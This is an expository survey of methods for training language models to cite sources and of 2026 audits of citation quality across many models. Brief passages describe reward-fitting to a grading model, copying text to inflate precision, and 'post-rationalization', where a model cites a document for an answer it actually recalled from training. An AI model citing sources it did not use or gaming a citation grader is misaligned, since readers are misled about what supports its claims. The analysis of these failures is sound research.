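Unlike prompts, second passes and constrained decoding, training changes the model itself. It alters the probabilities the model computes, including the probability of opening a citation marker after a claim and of each source number inside the marker.

### Learning from cited answers

Supervised training adjusts the model's parameters to make a finished answer with citations more likely, given a question and some sources. It does this by reducing the loss, which is the sum of −log P(token | everything before it) over the tokens of the answer.

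In a training example, the token after a claim is either an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or a full stop. Suppose 70% of the claims of some type carry a citation in the training data, and the model starts a citation after such claims with probability p. The average loss is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is smallest when p = 0.7. The model therefore learns to leave 30% of those claims uncited, the same share as in the training data.

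Thorough citing requires thorough examples, and these are expensive to write by hand. Zhang and colleagues had the large model GLM-4 write them for LongCite, in four steps:

1. GLM-4 reads a long document, makes up a question about it and answers the question without citing anything.
2. A program cuts the document into chunks of 128 tokens and uses each sentence of the answer to search for relevant ones. It keeps up to ten chunks per sentence and about 40 in all, so an answer of eight sentences gets five for each. GLM-4 then divides the answer into statements and cites chunks for them.
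3. A chunk can begin or end in the middle of a sentence, so the program adds the chunks on either side and numbers the complete sentences. GLM-4 picks out the run of sentences that supports the statement, such as 6 to 8, or reports that there is none.
4. The program discards the whole example if fewer than 20% of the statements have a citation.

Steps 2 and 3 are post-hoc citation. Zhang and colleagues had the answer written before adding citations because they had found that GLM-4 wrote worse answers when it did both in the same pass. They then trained models to write answers with citations in one pass, using examples whose citations another model had chosen after seeing the whole answer.

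LongCite started with 50,000 documents in English and Chinese and ended with 44,600 examples, so the last step removed roughly one in ten. It mixed these with 76,000 ordinary conversations to train two small models, LongCite-8B and LongCite-9B.

### What the training changed

The table shows how different training data affected the 9-billion-parameter model on LongBench-Chat, a set of 50 real questions about long documents. The models date from 2024, so the differences between rows matter more now than the scores themselves.

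| Training data | Citation recall | Citation precision | Answer correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full LongCite data | 57.6 | 78.1 | 67.6 |
| Same questions and answers, no citations | 7.6 | 15.6 | 57.4 |
| No 20% filter | 57.4 | 71.2 | 67.4 |
| Citations to separately retrieved sentences | 50.6 | 57.2 | 66.8 |

The model in the second row was trained on the same long documents but was shown how to cite only in a prompt with one example. It wrote malformed citations or none at all, so training a model to read long documents doesn't teach it to cite them.

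The filter, which removes answers with few citations, raised precision by 7 points but hardly changed recall, although one might expect recall to rise. Zhang and colleagues assume that GLM-4 wrote the sparsely cited answers largely from memory. If so, the few citations in those answers would often have been poor matches, and the filter would have removed bad examples. With only 50 questions and no repeated runs, some of the gain could also be chance.

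The method in the last row retrieved single sentences from all over the document, which produced strings of unconnected citation numbers such as `[3][7][15]`. It scored almost as well as the four-step pipeline when Zhang and colleagues tested it directly, but it made much worse training data.

Averaged over the whole benchmark, the trained 8B model had a citation F1 of 72.0 and the trained 9B model 69.2, both higher than the 65.8 of the pipeline that produced their training data. Zhang and colleagues think this shows potential for self-improvement. A simpler explanation is that the pipeline had to find support for an answer that GLM-4 had already written, whereas the trained models wrote their own answers and could learn to make statements that are easy to cite.

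Training also reversed the loss of correctness that citing causes. On LongBench-Chat, the model trained without citations fell from 64.6 to 57.4 in correctness when prompted to cite, whereas LongCite-9B scored 67.6 while citing. Across the benchmark, correctness averaged 70.4 after training with citations and 65.6 after training on the same answers without them. The biggest gain was in summarising government reports, where correctness rose from 46.4 to 59.6.

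Zhang and colleagues compared responses by hand and concluded that the citation numbers help the model keep track of which parts of the document it has used. Without them, the model relied heavily on the beginning of the document. The gain is smaller when LongCite-9B is compared with GLM-4-9B-chat, the developer's own version of the model, which scored 70.8 when it didn't have to cite. LongCite-9B had therefore learned to cite without scoring lower than a good model that doesn't.

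### FRONT: quotations first, then a preference for better answers

LongCite is trained only on good examples, while FRONT, the quote-first method that ReClaim outperformed on recall, is also trained on bad ones. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes FRONT's two training stages.

The training data for the first stage started with real Google queries. ChatGPT wrote a cited answer to each query from five web documents. A model trained on the human ratings from the 2023 audit of search engines filtered the answers, leaving about 8,000. ChatGPT then extracted the passages that supported each statement. The model trained on this data has to write all its quotations, each with a document number, before writing the answer.

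After this stage, the answers did not always agree with the quotations. The second stage therefore shows the model two answers that follow the same quotations. One is the good answer from the training data, a⁺. The other, a⁻, comes from a weaker model that had only a prompt to go by. The loss is

−log σ( β log[π(a⁺)/π₀(a⁺)] − β log[π(a⁻)/π₀(a⁻)] )

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability at the start of the stage, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how far the model may move from where it started. The loss falls as the good answer gains probability relative to the poor one.

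The table gives citation recall followed by citation precision, both scored by ALCE's rules, for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. Questions in the QAMPARI dataset have lists as answers.

| Training | ASQA | ELI5 | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted | 17.2 / 17.9 | 3.9 / 5.4 | 6.0 / 6.4 |
| Cited answers | 67.7 / 63.7 | 42.3 / 40.1 | 21.4 / 21.4 |
| Quotations, then cited answers | 70.7 / 64.5 | 47.6 / 44.8 | 22.5 / 22.6 |
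| The same, plus preference training | 77.7 / 69.9 | 58.6 / 55.3 | 24.7 / 24.8 |

Most of the improvement came from plain supervised training on 8,000 answers. Preference training added more than quoting first did, and it raised both recall and precision, so there is no sign of a trade-off between them.

It's less clear what the preference stage taught. The weaker models that supplied the bad answers included LLaMA 2 7B, which rarely cites when it is only prompted. If many of the bad answers had no citations, the model may mainly have learned to prefer answers with citations, and less about which source to choose. Training with bad answers that cite the wrong documents in every sentence would test this.

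FRONT doesn't constrain its quotations to match the source text, but human annotators found that between 86% and 94% of them came from the document the model named. The answers improved little overall, and on ELI5 they contained slightly fewer of the expected claims (9.2%) than those of the model trained on cited answers alone (9.6%).

### C2-Cite: separate signals for whether to cite and what to cite

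Supervised training treats a citation marker like any other text, although the token for "3" in a marker refers to a different document in each prompt. *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead makes each marker a single special token. The token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) is the average of the embeddings of all the words in the cited document, so it roughly summarizes that document's vocabulary. An average ignores word order, so two documents that use much the same words get markers with nearly the same embedding.

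At each step, a small classifier called the router decides whether the next token is a citation or ordinary text. If it is a citation, the model compares its current internal state with the embedding of every marker and picks the closest match. The router therefore learns whether to cite, and the comparison learns which document to name. Ordinary training has one loss for everything, but C2-Cite has four:

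L = L(text) + 0.2 L(which document) + 0.1 L(router) + 0.1 L(attention)

The last term pushes the model to attend to earlier citation markers as it continues, and more strongly to nearby ones.

Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on different-quality versions of SynSciQA, a synthetic dataset of cited answers. Each pair in the table gives recall first, then precision.

| Method and data | ASQA | ELI5 | QAMPARI |
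|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, SynSciQA | 31.6 / 36.9 | 15.2 / 19.7 | 5.5 / 14.9 |
| C2-Cite, SynSciQA | 65.2 / 72.8 | 43.3 / 52.4 | 14.3 / 26.8 |
| Ordinary training, SynSciQA++ | 46.9 / 47.4 | 25.4 / 26.3 | 25.0 / 26.2 |
| C2-Cite, SynSciQA++ | 74.4 / 76.3 | 53.9 / 55.8 | 26.9 / 32.8 |
| FRONT | 70.9 / 73.2 | 50.5 / 51.9 | 24.3 / 31.9 |

C2-Cite raised both measures in every comparison that used the same training data. On ASQA, most of the gain in citation F1 came from the document embeddings. Without them, the score fell from 75.3 to 48.8, close to the 47.1 achieved with ordinary training. C2-Cite leads FRONT by only a few points, and the two methods used different training data.

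The training data seem to have controlled coverage. The gap between precision and recall, which usually indicates uncited sentences, was narrower after training on SynSciQA++ than on SynSciQA in all six comparisons. For C2-Cite on ELI5, for example, it fell from 9.1 points to 1.9. This is the expected result if a model learns from its training examples how often to cite.

Yu and colleagues disagree with Zhang and colleagues about how training models to cite affects their answers. They found that ordinary training on SynSciQA++ produced less correct answers when the examples contained citations than when they didn't, and they suspect that citation markers disrupt patterns the model learned earlier. The results may differ because of the tasks, since keeping track of which text has been used is more valuable in a document of 100,000 tokens than with five short passages.

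### How a reward sets the trade-off

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program gives each a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This requires no example answers for the model to copy, but the developer has to decide how heavily to penalize an omitted citation compared with a wrong one.

Suppose an answer makes four claims, and the probabilities that the best available source supports each one are 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. The model cites one source per claim, starting with the claim whose source is most likely to support it.

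| Claims cited | Expected precision | Expected recall | F1 from these two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

If an answer has four claims, a reward for precision alone may be highest when the model cites only one. A reward for recall alone is highest when it cites all four, because recall doesn't penalize bad citations. A reward for F1, which combines precision and recall, may be highest when it cites three. The developer's choice of reward therefore sets the model's threshold for citing.

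### Rewarding each sentence and each citation

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, combined three rewards:

- For each fact that the answer should contain, +0.2 if it is there and −0.2 if not.
- For each sentence, +0.2 if its cited passages support it and −0.2 if not. An uncited sentence gets −0.2.
- For each citation, +0.2 if it helps to support its sentence and −0.2 if not.

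These weights imply a threshold for citing. Let p be the probability that the best source supports a sentence, and write w_R for the weight on sentences (recall) and w_P for the weight on citations (precision). Adding one citation has an expected reward of (2p − 1)(w_R + w_P), and leaving the sentence uncited gives −w_R. Citing is therefore better when

p > w_P / (2(w_R + w_P))

With equal weights, the threshold is 0.25, so the model should cite even when the source is more likely to be wrong than right. If precision counted three times as much as recall, the threshold would rise to 0.375. Without the recall reward, it would be 0.5. (It doesn't rise further because this scheme adds up points for each citation. A reward for average precision would favour only the safest citation, as in the table.)

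In reinforcement learning, the model also receives rewards at specific points in the text. It receives the reward for a citation at the closing bracket, the reward for a sentence at the end of that sentence, and the reward for facts at the end of the answer. The researchers compared this with a single total reward for the whole answer, which doesn't indicate which citation was wrong.

They also used the rewards in rejection sampling, a simpler method that needs no reinforcement learning. At each step, the model writes two possible next sentences for each of eight partial answers, and the program scores the 16 results and keeps the best eight. When the answers are complete, the model trains on the highest-scoring one.

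All versions began with supervised training on ChatGPT's cited answers. The table gives recall and then precision for LLaMA 2 7B.

| Training | ASQA | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompted | 14.1 / 15.3 | 14.4 / 8.9 |
| ChatGPT's answers | 74.8 / 68.0 | 49.7 / 45.7 |
| Rejection sampling and reinforcement learning, one total | 74.9 / 69.4 | 55.6 / 50.6 |
| Rejection sampling and reinforcement learning, separate rewards | 77.8 / 76.3 | 60.9 / 60.2 |

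Separate rewards worked better than one total, and precision rose more than recall, so training did more than lower the model's threshold for citing.

The researchers then removed rewards, using rejection sampling alone and training on each dataset separately. With all three rewards, recall on ASQA was 77.7% and precision was 75.0%. With only the reward for facts, recall fell to 49.5% but precision fell only to 67.5%. If each sentence had at most one citation, the model would have cited about 73% of its sentences. People attribute this pattern to generation-time citation, but here it resulted from a reward that ignored citations. Compared with all three rewards, the citation rewards alone gave slightly higher recall (79.4%) and precision (75.7%) but slightly fewer correct facts. Huang, Hu and colleagues always kept or removed the two citation rewards together, so they didn't test what either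 would do alone.

The same entailment model supplied the rewards and graded the results, so some of the gain may come from fitting the answers to that model's scoring. The answers became more extractive, meaning closer to the wording of the passages, which tends to raise entailment scores. The improvement carried over to ExpertQA, a dataset not used in training, where the share of supported sentences rose from 51% to 66% while the total number of sentences fell by 14%. The number of supported sentences therefore rose by about a tenth, so the trained model wasn't just dropping sentences that were hard to support.

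Training did not eliminate citation errors. Huang, Hu and colleagues report percentages that correspond to 19 errors in a sample of 30 responses. Twelve came from misreading the passages and one from mixing up document numbers. In the other six, the model cited irrelevant passages, sometimes after answering from memory, even though the reward makes a useless citation the worst possible outcome for a sentence, at −0.4 compared with −0.2 for no citation.

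### SelfCite: removing or isolating the cited text

*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang et al., 2025) computes the reward from the model's own probabilities, without an entailment model. It removes the cited text from the input and checks whether the model becomes less likely to write the same statement, which would mean that the citation was necessary. It also keeps only the cited text and checks whether the statement remains about as likely, which would mean that the citation was sufficient.

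Suppose a model writes the date of the Treaty of Paris with probability 0.60 given all the documents, 0.05 without the cited one, and 0.55 with only the cited one. The citation passes both tests, because removing the cited document lowers the probability sharply and keeping only that document barely lowers it. If another document gave the same date, the probability might stay near 0.55 without the cited one, and a good citation would look unnecessary. The same could happen with a famous date that the model has memorized.

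The second test can also penalise omissions. If a statement has no citation, keeping only the cited text leaves the model with no documents, and a statement that depended on one would become much less likely. Such a reward can therefore encourage coverage, but only for claims that the model needed its sources to make.

### DR Tulu: when a missing citation scores zero

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) present an open deep research model of the same name with 8 billion parameters. They first trained it on 16,000 examples of searching and answering, then used reinforcement learning on long reports. The model puts each cited claim between two tags, and the opening tag contains the source's identifier, so the model names its source just before it writes the claim.

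Most of the reward comes from rubrics, lists of criteria that another language model writes for each question and updates during training. A smaller part comes from citation scores. A judge gives each claim a recall score r and a precision score p, and combines them into f = 2rp/(r + p), or 0 if both are 0.

| Claim | r | p | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited, full support | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cited, partial support | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
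| Cited, irrelevant source | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncited, needed a citation | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncited, needed none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The citation reward is 0.6 times the average of f, plus 0.4 times the share of cited identifiers that exist. If a report has four claims, one for each row except the irrelevant source, the average of f is 0.67 and the reward is 0.8.

If the model adds a real but irrelevant source to the uncited claim that needed one, the claim still scores 0 and the reward stays at 0.8. A bad guess can't lower the score of a claim that needs a citation, so this reward sets the threshold for citing at zero. It probably doesn't discourage surplus sources either, because the judge assesses all the sources for a claim together. Citing too much lowers the reward only when a claim needed no citation. Deleting the unsupported claim would raise the reward to 0.93, though the rubrics encourage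 the model to keep useful content.

On ScholarQA-CS2, reinforcement learning raised both citation precision (by 25.2 points) and recall (by 20.0). The rubrics may have helped, because they can penalise undesirable behaviours that appear during training. Shao and colleagues give the example of copying retrieved text word for word to increase precision.

The citation reward's contribution is hard to isolate. Its judge called another model so often that training slowed dramatically, and the researchers switched the reward off after 650 steps because it had stopped improving. They switched it back on from step 3,350 until training ended at step 4,000, because citation quality had dropped. In a separate comparison, they continued one run both with and without the reward and found comparable performance. This suggests that the rubrics drove the overall gains, but the drop during the main run suggests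 that citation quality can decline without a reward for it.

### FineRef: training a model to correct its own citations

All of these models write the answer once and cannot go back and fix a bad citation. *FineRef* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write an attempt, list the errors in its citations, and then write a corrected answer. It distinguishes mismatches, where the passage doesn't support the sentence, from irrelevant citations, where the passage supports the sentence but has nothing to do with the question.

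To make training examples, the researchers had the model write an answer. One small program checked each citation for support, and another for relevance. GPT-4o then rewrote the answer to fix the errors. The researchers kept a rewrite only if its citation F1 was at least 0.8, its correctness was at least 0.45, and both scores were higher than the original answer's. After a first round of training, the model produced more examples itself, and the researchers kept those that passed the same test.

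Reinforcement learning followed, with separate rewards for each part of the output:

- The list of errors earns a point for each citation it classifies correctly and loses one for each mistake, averaged over the citations.
- The attempt and the correction each get +1 if they reach set levels of citation F1 and correctness, and −1 otherwise.
- The correction gets a further +1 if it is at least as good as the attempt on both measures, and −1 otherwise.

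Used alone, the last reward would favor poor attempts, because they are the easiest to improve on. The reward for the attempt's own quality counteracts this.

With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on ASQA, correction raised citation F1 from 77.4 to 84.7 and the share of expected facts in the answers from 38.6% to 43.1%. A version trained without the step that lists the errors reached an F1 of only 79.4. Leaving out the irrelevance category lowered correctness by 3.5 points and citation F1 by 3.1, so recognising off-topic sources helped the answers as well as the citations. These gains are more convincing because the model that checked support during training was not the one that graded the results.

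Some deep research agents lost citations when they rewrote their reports, which suggests that a chance to revise isn't enough. FineRef's results suggest that a model can learn to improve its citations by revising, at least for short answers from a few passages. The model still writes from left to right, but it can refer to a complete draft when it writes the final citations.

However, both error categories apply only to existing citations, so there is no label for a sentence that is missing a citation it needs. The correction can still add one, and the rewards encourage this because F1 includes recall. Peng and colleagues report only F1, so the improvement could come from adding missing citations, replacing bad sources, or dropping claims that had no good source.

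## How current models perform

Most of the training experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Large general-purpose models now cite nearly every claim without special training when the prompt tells them to. *Verifiable by Construction*, a September 2026 study of medical question answering, measured how often models cite their claims and, separately, whether the cited sources fully support them.

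### Fourteen models and four medical guidelines

The researchers used four American guidelines, on preventing heart disease, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. They picked 74 subsections and had GPT-4o-mini write three questions from each, for 222 in all. In each set of three, one question asks for a fact, one describes a patient, and one asks how to discuss a choice with a patient.

A separate model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, chose about four guideline sections for each question. This search ran once, so all fourteen models answered from the same text. In tests, DeepSeek's choices included the question's source section about 92% of the time.

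The prompt asked for two or three short sentences. After each claim, the model had to name a section and copy a short supporting passage from it word for word. The answers then went through four checks:

1. A program removes the citations and splits the answer into sentences, and a model picks out those that make a clinical claim.
2. A program checks whether each claim has a citation.
3. A program looks for the quotation in the cited section. It ignores small differences in formatting and allows an ellipsis.
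4. A model acting as judge sees the question, the claim and its quotations, and decides whether the quotations support every point in the claim.

The table shows the percentage of each model's claims that passed each check. The "full support" column measures citation recall, counting only the quotation as the source. The last column adds claims for which the researchers later found the missing evidence.

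| Model | Citation | Exact quotation | Full support | Full support after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98.5 | 97.6 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100.0 | 99.8 | 66.8 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100.0 | 96.5 | 60.3 | 92.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.5 | 97.9 | 59.2 | 91.2 |
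| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.0 | 94.5 | 36.4 | 86.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 92.1 | 90.2 | 36.3 | 81.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 66.1 | 55.2 | 21.1 | 43.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

The first eleven models cited over 92% of their claims, but full support ranged from 33% to 78%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 both attached an exact quotation to about 98% of their claims, but GPT-5.4 had full support for twice as many claims as Claude Opus 5.

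### Why Claude Opus 5 scores so low

Opus 5's quotations gave at least partial support to 99.7% of the claims they accompanied. In one answer, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from the twelfth week of pregnancy to lower the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation supported the dose and the purpose but not the starting week, so the claim did not count as fully supported.

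Of the 401 claims that Opus 5's quotes did not fully support, 347 had an extra detail like this one. Most of the others overstated their source, for example by making a recommendation stronger than the guideline does.

Opus 5 also writes longer claims, so each quotation has more to support. About half of its quoted claims had 35 words or more, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. But Opus 5 did worse at every length. Among claims under 25 words, 59% of Opus 5's had full support, compared with 81% of GPT-5.4's. If Opus 5 had written the same mix of lengths as GPT-5.4 and kept its own rate of full support at each length, its overall rate would have risen from about 38% to 45%, still far below GPT-5.4's 77%.

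Opus 5 averaged roughly 285 characters of quotation per claim, slightly more than GPT-5.4's 260, so it did not quote too little. The passages it quoted seem to have matched the main point of a claim but not the details.

### Looking for the missing evidence

When a claim includes an extra detail without support, the answering model may have invented it, or read it in the guidelines and failed to quote it. To find out which, the researchers gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash each partly supported claim with an extra detail, along with every section the answering model had read. DeepSeek had to copy out a passage containing the missing evidence, and a program checked that the copy matched the source exactly.

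With Opus 5, this worked for 316 of 345 claims and raised full support from 37.1% to 85.1%. The gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 shrank from 38.5 percentage points to 7.6. The search had therefore found most of the evidence, and Opus 5's claims mostly agreed with it, so the main fault was in choosing what to quote.

The figure of 85.1% may be slightly too high. The program checked only that each recovered passage existed, and DeepSeek alone judged whether it filled the gap. For every model, even the weakest, DeepSeek found a passage for at least 87% of the claims it searched on.

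Better quotations can't fix every claim. After recovery, 98 of Opus 5's 658 claims still lacked full support. Of these, 54 overstated the source by strengthening a recommendation, applying it to too many patients, or presenting an association as a cause, and the model would have to reword them. The prompt told models to write each claim before adding its quotation. Choosing the quotation first, as ReClaim does, might have prevented some of the overstatement, but the researchers didn't test that order.

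### The three small models

Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-4.1-mini failed much earlier. GPT-4.1-mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, GLM-4.7-Flash sometimes gave none, and Haiku 4.5 added summaries without citations. Between 21% and 34% of these three models' quotations failed the check for exact wording, compared with at most 5.5% for the other models.

These models cited sparsely without being precise. Even when they supplied an exact quotation, it fully supported the claim only 36% to 44% of the time. Recovery helped them less because many of their claims had no valid quotation to begin with.

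### How much depends on the test

The prompt prohibited claims that models couldn't back with a real quotation. A citation rate near 100% therefore shows that a model can follow this instruction, and the model might cite much less without it.

The prompt also asked for a "SHORT" quotation, which probably lowered support. When the researchers instead asked for a passage supporting "EVERY point the claim makes", full support rose to 54.0% for Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4. Quotations became about 27% longer across the fourteen models, and citation rates hardly changed for most of them. The original run happened to be a poor one for both models, so comparing against it exaggerates the gains. Against the average of three runs with the original prompt, Opus 5 gained about 13 points and GPT-5.4 about 10. The instructions caused part of the shortfall, but the gap between the two models remained.

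Every question came from a passage in the guidelines, so an answer always existed, which the researchers call a near-best case. Real questions often have no answer in the available sources, and a model then has to refuse or risk an unsupported claim. Two clinical professionals reviewed 135 questions from an earlier version of the set and asked for only minor edits, so the questions are reasonable, though they may not be typical of what clinicians ask.

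DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the sections, picked out the claims, judged support and searched for missing evidence, and was also one of the models tested. Its verdicts agreed well with those of two human raters on 70 examples (kappas of 0.86 and 0.81), although both raters co-wrote the paper. A stricter judge, Grok 4.3, found full support for 30% of Opus 5's quoted claims and 64% of GPT-5.4's, compared with DeepSeek's 38% and 77%. The percentages depend on the judge, but GPT-5.4 scored much higher than Opus 5 with both.

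### Deep research agents

Searching the open web is a harder task for a model than reading four sections of a guideline. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with a search tool, drawing on 130 research questions. A program extracted the citations from each model's reports, fetched the cited pages and checked whether each link worked. A model judged whether each page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the claim.

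For each of the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of citations passed the fact check. GPT-5.4 had one failed link in 2,159 checks, and 94% of its pages were relevant, but only 48% of its citations passed the fact check. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest pass rate, at 77%. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 69%, well above GPT-5.4, so Haiku's poor result on the medical questions was probably due in large part to the strict quotation format.

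These scores don't fully separate bad citations from missing ones, because the program applies each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. If a model cites once at the end of a paragraph, the program tests that source against sentences it may not have been meant to support. Citing rarely can therefore lower a model's accuracy score. Reported accuracy is higher on FACT, a benchmark that also checks whether a cited page supports its claim. It ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, according to the summary in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

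Onweller and colleagues also argue that citing more lowers accuracy, noting that OpenAI's models gave the most citations and generally scored below Anthropic's. This is weak evidence of a trade-off, because the two companies' models differ in many other ways. A second experiment is more informative because it compared the same model at different search limits. GPT-5.4's fact-check score fell from 79% with a limit of two tool calls to 46% with ten and 17% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 80% with two to 58% with 150. The links still worked and the pages stayed relevant.

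The researchers' explanation is that models confuse facts from different sources when they have too many to combine. The error rates that Hirsch and colleagues measured inside deep research systems are consistent with this explanation. Components that handled one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the sentences or extracts checked, while the AI-Q component that summarised all the documents from a search made mistakes in 62%. These components used different models, though, so the number of documents may not fully explain the difference.

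Invented sources now make up a small share of citation errors, at least for agents that search. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,863 citations from agents working on biomedical research questions. Only about 0.7% were fabricated, but 15.9% of the real ones didn't support the claims they were cited for.

Evidence on the newest models is thinner. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested how well six systems, including GPT-6 Astra, judged whether earlier papers had studied a research question. In one experiment, all six received the same papers, and independent checks rejected 26 of the 38 claims that a paper closely matched the question (68%, with a very wide interval of 38% to 100%). As with Opus 5's medical claims, a source could be related without supporting every claim the model made about it. When the systems checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones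 and kept 9 of the 12 right ones, so a second pass could catch many of these errors.

*LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), from the developers of a competing product, compares recent deep research systems. For citation quality, the system running on Claude Opus 5 scored 67, the one on GPT-5.6 Sol 64, and the one on Gemini 3.7 Flash 33. Systems earned points by meeting expert-written criteria for each task, so the scores don't show whether a system lost points for missing citations or for poor ones.

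### Search assistants

Many people see machine-written citations in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and checked the overviews with a small model trained to verify claims.

Of 24,060 statements, 20.8% were factual but had no citation. Excluding headings and conversational text, about 75% of statements had a citation. The checking model found support for 47.1% of the cited statements it could assess. Because it was stricter than human raters, the researchers corrected this estimate to 56.7% (95% interval 45.3% to 68.6%). These overviews were less thoroughly cited and less well supported than GPT-5.4's medical answers, though the questions and tests were quite different.

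Some of the gaps came from the 9.4% of overviews that had no citations. That share was 17.6% for questions where a bad answer could do the most harm, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions. The questions were long for web searches, and the share fell to 5.8% among shorter ones.

Citations looked much better in an audit from the spring. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 7,583 overviews for trending searches, split them into 98,020 claims, and found that 11.0% lacked proper support. In most of these cases the cited pages didn't mention the claim. In others, they contradicted it or disagreed with one another.

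The two audits used different standards for support. Xu and colleagues counted a statement as supported if any page cited in the overview supported it, and the typical overview cited eight pages. Agnoli and colleagues required support from a page cited for that particular statement. An overview can meet the first standard and fail the second if it cites the right page but attaches it to the wrong sentence or to none. The recovery test on the medical answers showed the same kind of problem. Trending searches were also much simpler than the health questions, which probably explains part of the difference in results.

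A chatbot's citation coverage depends first on whether it searches the web. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched for 825 of them and GPT-5.3-chat for only 140. Answers written without a search got higher quality ratings on average, so the models may have been right to skip it, but readers of those answers have no retrieved page to check. When the models searched, some of their claims matched pages they had found but not cited. Such dropped citations were also common in AI-Q.

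### What replaces "precise but sparse"

The 2025 comparison behind that description relied mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. For current systems, the table shows separately how many claims have a citation and how many of those have full support. It covers the health overviews and three of the models in *Verifiable by Construction*, for which it counts only citations with exact quotations. The recall figure for the overviews is a rough estimate that applies the corrected support rate to every cited statement.

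| System | Citation rate (%) | Cited claims with full support (%) | Citation recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 76.9 | 75.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.8 | 37.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 44.1 | 24.9 |
| AI Overviews, health | 75 | 57 | 42 |

If Opus 5 had supplied an exact quotation for every claim, with the same quality of support, its recall would have risen by less than one point. Recall would have risen by 19 points for Haiku 4.5 and about 14 for the overviews. Getting a strong model to cite more often therefore barely improves recall once it follows the citation instruction. To improve further, it needs to quote evidence for every detail or make narrower claims.

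Strong models with clear instructions cite almost everything they say, but their citations often support only part of a statement, so they are precise only if partial support counts. Sparse citing is still a problem in small models, in products that leave some statements uncited, and in research systems that lose citations between components.

These audits did not measure source coverage against a reference list. A model could cite a source for every claim and still leave out much of the relevant literature, because it can cite only what its search finds. Search limited coverage in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*.

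## Whether a citation shows what the model used

Precision, recall and source coverage compare a finished answer with documents, but they don't measure whether the model took a claim from the document it cites. Generation-time citation ought to be better at showing this, because the model has the documents in its input while it writes the claim, and its marker could record which one it used. A post-hoc pass has no record of where a sentence came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats generation-time markers as a model's explanation of its own output and classes post-hoc citations as unfaithful by design.

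A weakness of this argument is that the model usually selects a source only after it has written the claim. Van Dort and Heuss concluded from their patching experiments that the process that produces the citation can run in parallel with the one that produces the answer.

### Support without use

Wallat and colleagues define a citation as faithful if the model received the cited document, the document supports the claim, and the document had a causal effect on the claim. Most scoring methods test only whether the document supports the claim.

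Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?", with a document that says the capital is Berlin. If the model reads the answer in the document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model recalls the answer from training and then cites the document because it agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful. They call this post-rationalization. The reader sees the same sentence and citation in both cases, so only an experiment can distinguish them.

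Wallat and colleagues suggest two signs of a faithful citation. Changing the relevant fact in the cited document should change the answer or how the model arrives at it, and adding an irrelevant document should not change the citations. Researchers have since based an experiment on each sign.

### Planting the answer's words in another document

Wallat and colleagues tested the second sign on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model from Cohere, using real Google queries from Natural Questions:

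1. The model answers a question from five passages and attaches citations to short phrases, typically about four tokens long.
2. The researchers copy one cited phrase onto the end of a document that the model had not cited for it.
3. The model answers again with the altered document in its input.
4. If the phrase reappears, they check whether the model now cites the altered document for it.

In one case, the model correctly named Carl Weathers as the actor who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model cited that passage as well as the two it had cited before.

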